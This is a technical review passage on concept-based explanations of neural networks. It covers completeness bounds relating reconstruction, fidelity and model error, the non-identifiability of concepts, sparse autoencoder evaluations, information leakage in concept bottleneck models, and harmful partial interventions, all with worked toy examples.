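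This formula does not require training a decoder, but it shows a weakness in the completeness score. Yeh and colleagues kept g in the calculation so that the score would reflect the network's own parameters. But g does not appear in the formula, because an unrestricted decoder can choose, for each concept value, an activation for which g gives the desired answer. The score therefore depends only on how often concepts and outputs occur together. As with TCAR scores, a leaf that appeared in every apple photograph and in no other would count as perfectly sufficient and necessary, even if the network ignored it.

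Such correlations can still help find problems. Feng and colleagues compared concepts with the predictions of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. They identified 13 irrelevant concepts that were too common among images assigned to certain classes, such as "ear" for "bottle". Subtracting these concepts from the text representations of ten classes raised the F1 score from 0.68 to 0.70.

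They also describe TCAV as a measure of necessity, but their proof applies only at the last layer, for a version of TCAV that averages the derivatives instead of counting their signs. The proof guarantees that the two measures differ by less than 0.1 only if the activations of every image in the class lie within about 3 degrees of the class's weight vector.

### From reconstruction to output

Kůr and colleagues define completeness directly in terms of the model's output and connect it to the reconstruction of the activations. In their framework, a decoder D turns the concept representations ĉ = E(z) back into a latent representation, and E and D together form a concept autoencoder A. The dictionary learning methods described earlier all have this form, with the coefficients as ĉ and the weighted sum of directions as D(ĉ).

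Feeding the reconstruction into the rest of the network gives a second model, which they call the induced model:

f_A(x) = g(D(E(h(x)))).

It is a model whose prediction passes through the concepts, but it may disagree with the network the analyst wants to explain. Kůr and colleagues define three errors, each of which is the square root of the average squared distance between two functions' values over the inputs.

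- The reconstruction error, RE, compares the activations h(x) with their reconstruction D(E(h(x))).
- The fidelity error, FE, compares the network's output f(x) with the induced model's output f_A(x).
- The model completeness error, MCE, is the smallest error with which any function q can recover f(x) from the concept representations E(h(x)).

Their main result is a chain of inequalities:

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE.

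The first inequality holds because g∘D is one of the functions q that the definition of MCE allows, and its error is FE. The best q therefore has an error of at most FE.

The second inequality assumes that g never stretches the distance between two latent representations by more than a factor L, known as its Lipschitz constant:

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖.

Let z be the activations for an input and z′ their reconstruction. The left side is then the difference between f(x) and f_A(x), and the right side is L times the reconstruction error for that input. Squaring both sides, averaging over the inputs and taking the square root gives FE ≤ L × RE.

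Suppose the rest of the network computes g(z) = 3z₁ + 4z₂. Its output changes fastest in the direction (3, 4), so L = √(3² + 4²) = 5. The table shows three decoders, each of which reconstructs the activations with its own error vector, which is the same for every input.

| Error vector | RE | Bound, 5 × RE | FE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
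| (0.4, −0.3) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |

The first error points in the direction that changes the output most, so FE reaches the bound. The last error is just as large but perpendicular to (3, 4), so it doesn't change the output. MCE is 0 in all three cases because a function q can add back the constant that the decoder leaves out.

The bound is useful only if L is moderate. Yeh and colleagues had warned that a good reconstruction at an inner layer might not preserve the output, because the later layers of a deep network can turn small differences into large ones. The theorem is consistent with this, since L is large for such a network. If the reconstruction is exact, FE and MCE are both 0 for any L.

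The reverse does not hold, because an explanation can recover the output without reconstructing the activations. In the same example, let the only concept be the number v = 3z₁ + 4z₂, with the decoder D(v) = (3v/25, 4v/25). The induced model computes 9v/25 + 16v/25 = v, so FE and MCE are both 0, but the reconstruction can be arbitrarily far from the activations. The explanation is complete but useless because its only concept is the output itself.

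### Three ways to divide up a prediction

For individual predictions, completeness can also mean that the concepts' contributions to a class score, plus a baseline, add up to that score. Kůr and colleagues study three rules for calculating these contributions. Let γ = g∘D be the function from concept representations to the score, and let b = γ(0) be the score when every concept is set to 0.

| Rule | Contribution of concept i |
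|---|---|
| Insertion | γ(only concept i) − b |
| Occlusion | γ(all concepts) − γ(all except concept i) |
| Gradient-times-input | slope of γ along concept i, multiplied by the value of concept i |

If each concept is a single number and γ is affine, it has the form

γ(ĉ) = b + a₁ĉ₁ + … + a_kĉ_k.

All three rules then give aᵢĉᵢ. Insertion produces b + aᵢĉᵢ and subtracts b. Under occlusion, the baseline and the other concepts cancel. The slope is aᵢ everywhere, so multiplying it by ĉᵢ gives the same result. These contributions and b add up exactly to the induced model's score. The same holds when each concept is a vector, with a dot product in place of aᵢĉᵢ.

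They need not add up to the original network's score, because the induced model may differ from the network. The total discrepancy, which Kůr and colleagues call the attribution error, satisfies

attribution error ≤ FE + additivity error,

where the additivity error is the gap between the sum of the contributions and the induced model's score. For an affine γ, the additivity error is 0 and the attribution error equals FE. This covers most discovery methods when the analyst explains a class score from the last layer before the output. Turning the scores into probabilities usually makes γ nonlinear again.

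*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) had already proposed concept contributions that add up to the prediction. It represents each concept by a subspace with several dimensions instead of a single direction. Kůr and colleagues show that MCD's result is a special case of theirs, in which the reconstruction is exact because MCD also counts the leftover part of the activations as a component. Any set of concepts becomes complete in this sense once the leftover part is included.

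When γ is not affine, the rules can disagree. The label predictor in the fruit example multiplies the scores for "round" (0.9) and "small" (0.3), which gives 0.27 for "apple", with a baseline of 0.

| Rule | "Round" | "Small" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

Insertion gives neither concept any credit, because one factor alone produces 0. The other two rules credit each concept with the entire score, so they count it twice.

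Kůr and colleagues bound this error by the curvature of γ. If the gradient of γ changes by at most M times the distance moved, then for all three rules

additivity error ≤ M × √(average of ‖ĉ‖⁴).

The proof replaces γ with a straight-line approximation. For a single input, this changes the total score by at most ½M‖ĉ‖² and each individual contribution by at most ½M‖ĉᵢ‖². The bounds on the contributions also add up to ½M‖ĉ‖², so the combined bound is M‖ĉ‖². In the fruit example, M = 1 and ‖ĉ‖² = 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9, so the combined bound is 0.9. The actual error is 0.27 for each rule.

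Even if the additivity error is small, the contributions of single concepts may be a poor guide to the effect of combinations. Suppose a predictor outputs the larger of the scores for "round" and "small", and both scores are 1. Removing either concept alone doesn't change the output, so occlusion gives each a contribution of 0, even though the output depends only on these two concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes looking for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the model's behaviour when an analyst erases all other concepts. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the behaviour. In this example, "round" alone and "small" alone are both abductive explanations, and the only contrastive explanation contains both. Finding these sets is a stricter requirement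 than completeness because the analyst has to identify which concepts the output depends on.

### How loose the bounds are

Kůr and colleagues tested their bounds on ResNet-50. In each of three runs, they took 25,000 ImageNet photographs, fitted the autoencoders on half and measured the errors on the other half. They used principal components, non-negative factorisation, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, each with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. They applied each method at two points, just before the final layer and one step earlier, where the network has separate activations for 49 locations in the image. The rest of the network is affine from both points, so they could calculate L exactly.

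All the bounds held, but FE was far below L × RE. It was about a quarter of the bound before the final layer and about a tenth at the earlier point, with little difference between methods or numbers of concepts. L is set by the direction to which the output is most sensitive, but the actual errors were spread over many directions, which accounts for a factor of about 0.26. At the earlier point, errors at different locations also partly cancelled when the network averaged over them, which contributed another factor of about 0.38.

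MCE is harder to measure because nobody can try every function q. New predictors fitted to the concept representations had at most about 9% less error than g∘D. So g∘D was close to the best predictor found, but a better one may exist.

For the four methods with affine decoders, the three attribution rules agreed and the contributions added up almost perfectly, with an additivity error below 0.00002. But the fidelity error for the predicted class's score was about 6, so contributions can add up to a score that differs from the network's own.

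The curvature bound was too loose to be useful. For the nonlinear decoder, the bound on the attribution error was between about 1,700 and 2,700, several hundred times the actual error. Gradient-times-input had the smallest additivity error, at most 0.25, compared with up to 3.5 for insertion and 4.5 for occlusion. Adding concepts reduced the nonlinear autoencoder's fidelity error but left the attribution error for insertion almost unchanged, because the additivity error grew.

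If an analyst splits the network at an earlier layer, with several nonlinear layers after it, L has no such exact formula and the analyst must bound it instead. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but it may be much too high. The guarantees are therefore most informative for class scores at the end of the network.

### Complete sets of meaningless concepts

A large model completeness error means that no predictor can recover the output from the concepts, so the network must be using something they leave out. But the concepts may not explain the output even when the error is small.

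Let T be any invertible transformation of the concept representations. Replace the encoder with E′ = T∘E and the decoder with D′ = D∘T⁻¹. The new decoder undoes the transformation before it does anything else, so

D′∘E′ = D∘T⁻¹∘T∘E = D∘E.

The reconstruction, the induced model, RE and FE all stay the same. MCE is also unchanged, because any predictor q that worked on the old concepts can be replaced with q∘T⁻¹. But T can mix the concepts so thoroughly that none of them keeps its meaning.

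For example, in the earlier comparison of factorisation methods, non-negative factorisation found "round" and "small", while principal component analysis found "overall activity" and "round rather than small". Both reproduced the activations exactly. Apart from scaling, the second pair is the sum and difference of the first, so either pair determines the other. With the class weights used there (1, 1 and −1), the two pairs give the following contributions.

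| Photograph | Score | "Round" | "Small" | "Overall activity" | "Round rather than small" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermelon | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Strawberry | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Apple | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Each pair of contributions adds up to the score, so both explanations are complete for the model's output and for its attributions. The first explanation attributes the apple's score to roundness, reduced a little by small size. In the second, neither property appears to matter. No completeness measure ranks one above the other, so choosing between them requires other grounds, such as the requirement that coefficients be non-negative, or evidence that people recognise the concepts.

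An analyst can achieve perfect completeness even more simply by treating every unit of the layer as a concept and setting E and D to the identity. The reconstruction is then exact, but the explanation is just the list of activations that concepts were supposed to replace.

Mixed concepts can mislead someone who acts on them. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. The concept "darkness" had contributed to the error, and most training photographs of jack-o'-lanterns had dark backgrounds. An engineer could respond by adding photographs taken in daylight. If the method had mixed darkness with another property, the contributions could have added up to the classifier's output equally well without revealing the problem. Leemann and colleagues need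 additional assumptions, such as the conditions of independent component analysis given earlier, to guarantee that a method recovers the separate properties.

Kůr and colleagues do not claim that recovering a model's output is enough to explain it. They write that "the semantic meaning of concepts requires separate evaluation" and that their guarantees do not show that anyone could use the concepts to predict the model's outputs.

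Experiments with sparse autoencoders suggest that this problem also arises in practice. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true concepts, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. Autoencoders that reconstruct activations equally well can therefore recover very different numbers of true concepts. Because 71% is far from exact, the experiment does not show whether this would also happen with nearly perfect reconstruction.

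They also trained autoencoders on a language model's activations while keeping some components at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on common tests. For example, on a test of how well a written description of a concept predicts when the concept is active, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when the output was almost fully preserved. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, with different amounts of text. They then measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next word remained when they replaced its activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. On this measure, where 1 means no loss, one type of autoencoder scored 0.979 after training on 5 million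 tokens (words or parts of words) and 0.987 after 500 million. But only 2.2% of the concepts from the 5-million-token run closely matched a concept from the 500-million-token run. For the 50-million-token run, the share was 29%.

Many of the remaining concepts had a recognisable counterpart in the larger run, but counterparts can differ in meaning. In one moderately similar pair, from another type of autoencoder, the first concept was automatically described as "words related to medical topics", while the second responded to mathematical expressions and code. Two analysts, each using one of the autoencoders, could report nearly the same fidelity but give different accounts of what the model represents.

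## Whether concept representations may carry extra information

A concept score can be right for every input and still contain information beyond whether the concept applies. Suppose a classifier scores "round" at 0.90 for apples, 0.95 for oranges and watermelons, and 0.05 for strawberries. With a cut-off of 0.5, all of these scores are right. But the exact scores also separate apples from oranges, which the true value of "round" cannot do because both fruits are round. Researchers call this leakage.

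Espinosa Zarlenga defines two forms of it. Let Ĉᵢ be the representation of concept i and Cᵢ its true value.

- Leakage of the task label: I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y)
- Leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)

If the four fruits are equally common, the score for "round" has both.

| Information about | True value of "round" | Score for "round" |
|---|---|---|
| whether the fruit is an apple | 0.12 bits | 0.81 bits |
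| whether the fruit is small | 0.12 bits | 0.31 bits |

These definitions use a yes-or-no annotation as the standard, so they also count as leakage some information that arguably belongs to the concept. Apples are a little less round than most oranges, and their roundness scores might reflect that. A score that expresses the encoder's confidence will also vary with how clearly a photograph shows the concept. Some leakage is therefore hard to avoid unless the scores are rounded to yes or no, and researchers disagree about how much harm it does.

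### Why training produces leakage

When a concept is present, the cross-entropy loss is 0.105 for a score of 0.90 and 0.051 for a score of 0.95. If the difference in scores lets the label predictor distinguish apples from oranges, the drop in label loss can outweigh the small increase in concept loss, so joint training can favour an encoder that leaks.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) measured when concept representations carry extra information, which is called leakage. Leakage increased when the concept loss had a low weight and when the model represented yes-or-no concepts as logits instead of scores between 0 and 1. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear label predictor for a task that is not linear in the concepts increased it in 7 of 9.

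The last result means that even a complete set of concepts can leak. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of "round" and "small" is true. A weighted sum of the true values cannot represent this rule, but an encoder can shift its scores away from the true values so that a weighted sum of the scores can.

| Fruit | Label | Score for "round" | Score for "small" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
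| Pineapple | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Watermelon | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 1.49 |
| Strawberry | 1 | 0.49 | 1 | 1.49 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and the rule "the sum is above 1.25" labels every fruit correctly. A user who looked at the weights would conclude that the model only adds roundness and smallness.

### The case against leakage

The most practical objection is that leakage makes interventions unpredictable. In the first example, a label predictor could learn to output "apple" for small fruit whose score for "round" is between 0.5 and 0.925. A user who sees an apple might confirm that it is round by setting the score to 1. That moves the score out of the range for apples, so the predictor's correct answer becomes wrong even though the fruit is round.

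Leakage can also cause an explanation to omit information that drove the prediction. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the model encodes signs of spread in its concept scores, a doctor who reads the scores cannot see that those signs influenced the recommendation. Changing the grade could also change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

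A third concern is that leaked information may become unreliable when the data change. For instance, the gap between 0.90 and 0.95 might come from the backgrounds of the apple photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern but argues that it is not specific to concept-based models, because all neural networks can learn such shortcuts. That is true, but bottleneck models performed better than an ordinary network when the backgrounds were reshuffled in the 2020 bird experiment, and leakage can remove that advantage.

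The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it. This removes the gap between 0.90 and 0.95, but systematic errors can still reveal the label. If an encoder classified every orange as "not round", even the rounded value would carry more information about apples than true roundness does. Training the encoder separately from the label predictor means that such errors no longer help reduce its training loss.

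Rounding concept scores often lowers accuracy, but Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, recovers some of the loss by modelling which concepts tend to occur together. On bird photographs, Park's model identified 72.4% of the species using binary concepts, compared with 67.5% for a standard model with unrounded scores. However, better concept predictions cannot supply information that the concept set lacks.

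### Measuring leakage

Ordinary accuracy scores do not reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on images of simple 3D objects, both of which predicted the concepts and labels almost perfectly. They then replaced all the predicted concepts with true ones. One model did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower.

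Their main measure is the concepts-task leakage score, which divides the excess information about the label by the label's entropy:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y)).

For "round" in the first example, this is (0.81 − 0.12)/0.81 = 0.85. A second score measures leakage between concepts by comparing two learned representations with each other, whereas the definition above compares a learned representation with another concept's true value. The second score is the same in both directions, so it does not identify which representation contains the extra information.

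Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues also take an information-theoretic approach in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). Espinosa Zarlenga credits both groups with distinguishing the two forms of leakage. In practice, researchers can only estimate these quantities, because most representations are continuous and some have many dimensions.

Parisini and colleagues compared their scores with the accuracy that models lost when all concepts were corrected. Across eight datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for the concepts-task score and from 0.41 to 0.86 for the interconcept score. An earlier measure, which trains small networks to predict one concept from another's representation, had correlations from −0.06 to 0.82. The new scores are a useful but inexact warning sign, since the correlation of 0.49, for images of skin lesions, accounts for only about a quarter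 of the variation.

The concepts-task score can also fail to detect leakage. If an encoder often gets roundness wrong, the information it loses about the concept can cancel out the information it leaks. The score also measures each concept separately, so it misses information that only a combination of concepts reveals. For instance, the third decimal places of two concept scores might each look random on their own but match only for apples.

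*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true concepts. With "round" and "small", the best possible accuracy on the four fruits is 75%, so a model that classifies all four correctly has a leakage of 0.25. This measure does take combinations of concepts into account, but it detects leakage only when the leakage raises accuracy above that limit.

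### A penalty that creates a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces extra information in concept representations to the training objective. The task loss rewards representations that contain information about the label, and the concept loss rewards each representation for containing its concept. Neither loss penalises anything else a representation contains, so a representation could encode the entire input image and still keep both losses low.

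They add a penalty on what a representation reveals about the input beyond its own concept, which is I(Ĉⱼ;X|Cⱼ). Written out, this quantity is the average of

log [p(ĉⱼ|x) / p(ĉⱼ|cⱼ)].

The encoder determines the numerator, but nobody knows the denominator, which is how the representation is distributed over all inputs with the same concept value. Almudévar and colleagues therefore introduce a distribution r(ĉⱼ|cⱼ) that they can choose. Multiplying and dividing by r inside the logarithm splits the quantity into two averages:

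I(Ĉⱼ;X|Cⱼ) = E[KL(p(ĉⱼ|x) ‖ r(ĉⱼ|cⱼ))] − E[KL(p(ĉⱼ|cⱼ) ‖ r(ĉⱼ|cⱼ))].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. Dropping the second term therefore leaves an upper bound. The researchers then assume that the encoder outputs Eⱼ(x) plus normally distributed noise with variance σ², and that r is a normal distribution with the same variance and mean μ(cⱼ). The bound becomes the average of

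(Eⱼ(x) − μ(cⱼ))² / 2σ².

The penalty thus pulls each representation towards a fixed target for its concept's value. For yes-or-no concepts, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, with σ = 1. Scores of 0.90 and 0.95 correspond to logits of 2.20 and 2.94, so the penalty is 0.32 for apples and 0.002 for oranges. Reducing the penalty moves both logits towards 3, and the difference that revealed the label disappears.

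The paper presents the bound as an equality, but the equality holds only if r matches the true distribution. A penalty of 0 guarantees that there is no leakage, but the penalty can also be positive when there is none. For example, if the encoder output 1 for every round fruit and −1 for every other fruit, nothing would leak, but the penalty would still be 2.

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties that matter for the task out of the concept set. They then estimated how much the representations reduced uncertainty about these properties beyond what the true concepts revealed. The first two datasets in the table show simple objects in controlled scenes.

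| Dataset | Reduction: no concepts | Reduction: standard bottleneck | Reduction: strongest penalty | Task accuracy: standard | Task accuracy: strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
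| Animals | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the photographs, the standard bottleneck's representations contained almost as much of the omitted information as those of a network trained without concepts, which supports the claim in the paper's title. On the simple scenes, the penalty removed the leakage completely, but accuracy fell sharply because the remaining concepts carry little information about the label. The researchers argue that this loss should not count against the method, since the lost accuracy came from information outside the concepts.

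The penalty barely helped on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the encoders made mistakes there. Every model with concepts predicted them perfectly on the simple scenes, but with only about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When an encoder mistakes an absent concept for a present one, its output depends on something in the image other than the true concept. The penalised quantity can therefore reach 0 only if the encoder makes no mistakes or its representations carry no information.

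### The case for some leakage

When a concept set is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot use the information the set lacks, so it loses accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga considers incomplete sets normal and argues that users will not accept this loss. The aim should then be to control leakage so that it does not interfere with interventions.

He calls leakage benign if each representation Ĉᵢ splits into a part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention changes, and a residual Rᵢ, which it leaves alone, and two conditions hold:

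- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C), where R contains all the residuals. They supply the information about the label that the concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means all concepts except i. The information that a concept adds about the label is in the part that an intervention changes.

For the four fruits, a residual that encodes redness supplies the 0.50 bits that "round" and "small" lack, so sufficiency holds.

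However, the localisation condition, taken literally, excludes this sensible design. If someone knows only whether a fruit is small, learning whether it is round adds 0.19 bits of information about the label. If they also know whether it is red, roundness adds 0.50 bits, because only roundness then separates apples from strawberries. The two sides of the condition therefore differ by 0.31 bits, even though the concepts are exact and the residual contains only the missing property. Espinosa Zarlenga describes benign leakage as necessary for a model that is both accurate and responsive to interventions, but this example suggests that the condition needs a different form.

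To encourage sufficiency, he adds a loss under full intervention. During training, the model's concepts are set to their true values while its residuals stay as they are, and the loss measures the resulting error in the label. If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest possible value is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The first term on the right does not depend on the model, so minimising the loss maximises I(Y;R|C), the information in the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that an intervention replaces exactly the concept part of each representation, so it assumes localisation. The paper offers only a hypothesis for why localisation might arise in practice, which is that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the supplied concept values is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

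In an experiment that supports this hypothesis, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with no concept loss and overwrote 22 of its units with true concept values during training. The units still learned to predict the concepts, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.81. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so chance is 0.5.

### The bird experiment with 22 concepts

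The main comparison is between two models on bird photographs, using only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. The leaky model has 500 free units alongside its concept scores, and its training includes the loss under full intervention. The second model is an independently trained bottleneck, chosen because it leaks very little.

| | Leaky model | Independent bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 73.3% | 47.6% |
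| Concept ROC-AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

Correcting the leaky model's concepts also improved its accuracy. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the other model was with all 22 concepts corrected. A model with the same free units but trained without the added loss hardly benefited from corrections. Leakage therefore did not prevent useful interventions, but how much they helped depended on the training method.

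Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five belonged to the same concepts, about as many as for two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the added loss, the overlap was 2.0. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts in a similar way, but it does not show how much of the prediction comes from them. If five concepts had weights of 1 and 500 free units had weights of 0.1, the concepts would fill the top five places even though the free units had ten times as much total weight.

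Similar concept scores also provide little evidence about leakage. The free units lie outside those scores, so they can carry any amount of information without affecting the scores' accuracy.

If a model's accuracy improves after users correct its concepts, that is ambiguous evidence that the model uses those concepts. In concept embedding models, a correction selects one of a concept's two vectors. Parisini and colleagues found that, on two of five datasets, the vector matching the true concept value contained more information about the label than the other one. Selecting the correct vector may then improve the prediction partly because that vector leaks more information about the label, even if the model makes little use of the concept itself.

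The case for benign leakage is strongest when the extra information is kept apart from the values that users change. On animal photographs, with only 9 of 85 concepts, some models without free units also became more accurate than the independent bottleneck after training with the new loss. But their accuracy fell when the first concepts were corrected, because each correction overwrote leaked information along with the concept's score.

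### When correcting a concept does harm

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, showed that the two conditions do not guarantee useful corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = (average loss after correcting S) − (average loss before any correction).

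The proof uses a counterexample, illustrated here with a fruit's price. Being round adds 1 to the price, and being red adds 10. "Round" is a named concept, "red" is not, and the two are independent. The residual records only whether the predicted value of "round" equals the true value of "red".

| For a fruit that is round but not red | Value of "round" | Residual | Inferred value of "red" | Predicted price | True price |
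|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 (wrong) | same | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the correction | 1 | same | 1 | 11 | 1 |

Correcting "round" changes the meaning of the residual, so the model now treats the fruit as red. If the encoder is wrong about roundness in a fraction p of cases and redness adds b to the price, the average squared error rises from p to b²p. The harm can be arbitrarily large because b can be any size, even though localisation holds exactly in this example and sufficiency holds as closely as desired if p is small enough.

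Whether the harm can be "arbitrarily" large depends on the scale of the label, though. For large b, the harm is about 4p times the variance of the price, so it shrinks relative to the spread of prices as the encoder improves. The share of exactly correct prices does not change, because the correction only worsens answers that were already wrong. The example is also not evidence against the loss under full intervention, which would penalise this residual heavily. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that benign leakage alone does not make a model respond well to interventions, because the response also depends on the label predictor. The theorem confirms this and gives a concrete mechanism.

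The loss under full intervention covers only the case where every concept has been corrected, but a busy user will correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues tested partial correction by training models with free units on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts, then correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the loss under full intervention, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss, but 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one state that was worse than no correction.

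To reduce this, they add a monotonic loss, which penalises any increase when one more concept is corrected:

average of max(0, loss after the next correction − loss before it).

With this addition, the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the worst average harm along the sampled orders fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

The percentages are more alarming than the size of the increases, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any intermediate point. A rise of 0.0054 corresponds to lowering the probability of the correct species from, for example, 0.600 to 0.597. However, these are averages over all test images, so small benefits to many images could hide large harm to a few. A doctor correcting a finding on one x-ray needs to know how often a correction causes such large harm.

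The experiments also do not establish how much of the harm comes from leakage, because every model had free units. A model without free units can perform worse after partial corrections if the corrections produce a combination of concepts that never occurred in training. Harm was more common when the 50 concepts left more of the species information unexplained, which is consistent with leakage contributing to the harm but does not isolate its effect.

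### What experiments could settle

Researchers could test whether leakage makes corrections less reliable by training pairs of models that differ only in whether they have free units, using concept labels that describe individual images. They would then correct a few concepts in the order a professional would choose, and count how often a correction lowers the probability of the correct label for a single image. If this happened no more often with free units, even when the concepts are incomplete, the objection about interventions would be much weaker. Repeating the test on data from another hospital or camera would show whether leaked information is especially fragile. A clear increase in harmful corrections in either test would support the critics.

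No such experiment can decide whether a leaky model is interpretable, because the two sides use the word differently. For Parisini and colleagues, a model is interpretable if its output can be traced "deterministically and uniquely" to the values of meaningful concepts. A model that gives different answers for two photographs with the same concept values is therefore not interpretable, however well it responds to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga instead measures substitutes for interpretability, such as concept accuracy and the response to interventions, and calls most objections about interpretability unfalsifiable because they lack a definition, though Parisini and colleagues do give one.

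He also argues that incomplete concepts prevent any model from fully explaining its predictions, whether it leaks or not. This conflates completeness for the task with completeness for the model's output. Concepts that are incomplete for the task can still be complete for the model's output if there is no leakage, but leakage makes them incomplete for the output as well. The more accurate model may still be the better choice, but its user won't have a full account of each prediction.

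The two sides' designs are more similar than their titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, adding a separate variable for the information that the concepts lack, so that the concept representations can stay free of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga's best-performing example has the same basic layout, with free units beside the concept scores.

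## Whether explanation by concepts costs accuracy

Networks that predict through an incomplete set of concepts tend to lose accuracy, which is the main reason designers tolerate leakage. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues argue that "the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design", and they report a language model that follows their theory and predicts text as well as an opaque one. However, they also derive the trade-off from a basic theorem of information theory in the same paper.

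### Two ways to lose information

In a bottleneck, the encoder computes concept scores Ĉ from the latent representation Z, and the label predictor computes the prediction Ŷ from Ĉ. The data processing inequality states that calculations on a variable cannot add information about anything else, so

I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(Y;Ĉ) ≤ I(Y;Z).

Each variable is a function of the one before it, so the total loss has two parts:

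I(Y;Z) − I(Y;Ŷ) = I(Y;Z|Ĉ) + I(Y;Ĉ|Ŷ).

The term I(Y;Z|Ĉ) is the information about Y that Z contains but the concepts leave out. The term I(Y;Ĉ|Ŷ) is the information about Y that the concepts contain but the label predictor loses, for example because it must be linear.

Suppose a packing plant rejects fruit that is too small or too large for its boxes. Size takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the label is the square of the size. The best straight line through these points is flat, so the best linear predictor gives every fruit the same score. Its prediction therefore contains no information about the label, even though size determines the label completely.

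Barbiero and colleagues conclude that no linear model can extract all the information when a label depends on the square of a concept. This is true in the packing plant example but not in general. If the concept is a diameter of 1, 2 or 3 and the label is its square, the linear model predicts a different value for each diameter, so its predictions still identify the label.

| Concept values | Labels | Best linear predictions | Information lost | Mean squared error |
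|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.92 of 0.92 bits | 0.22 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 9 | 0.67, 4.67, 8.67 | 0 of 1.58 bits | 0.22 |

The error is the same in both cases, although one predictor loses all the information and the other loses none. Mutual information is therefore a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost through the restriction. A simpler argument is that models that predict through the concepts are a subset of all models, so the best of them cannot be more accurate than the best model overall.

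Both arguments concern the best possible models, but with limited data, a restriction can help a network learn, as it did for the knee x-rays in 2020.

### Adding a residual without displacing the concepts

A residual is a path from input to prediction that does not pass through the named concepts. In the simplest design, the model adds its output to that of the label predictor:

f(z) = q(ĉ(z)) + r(z).

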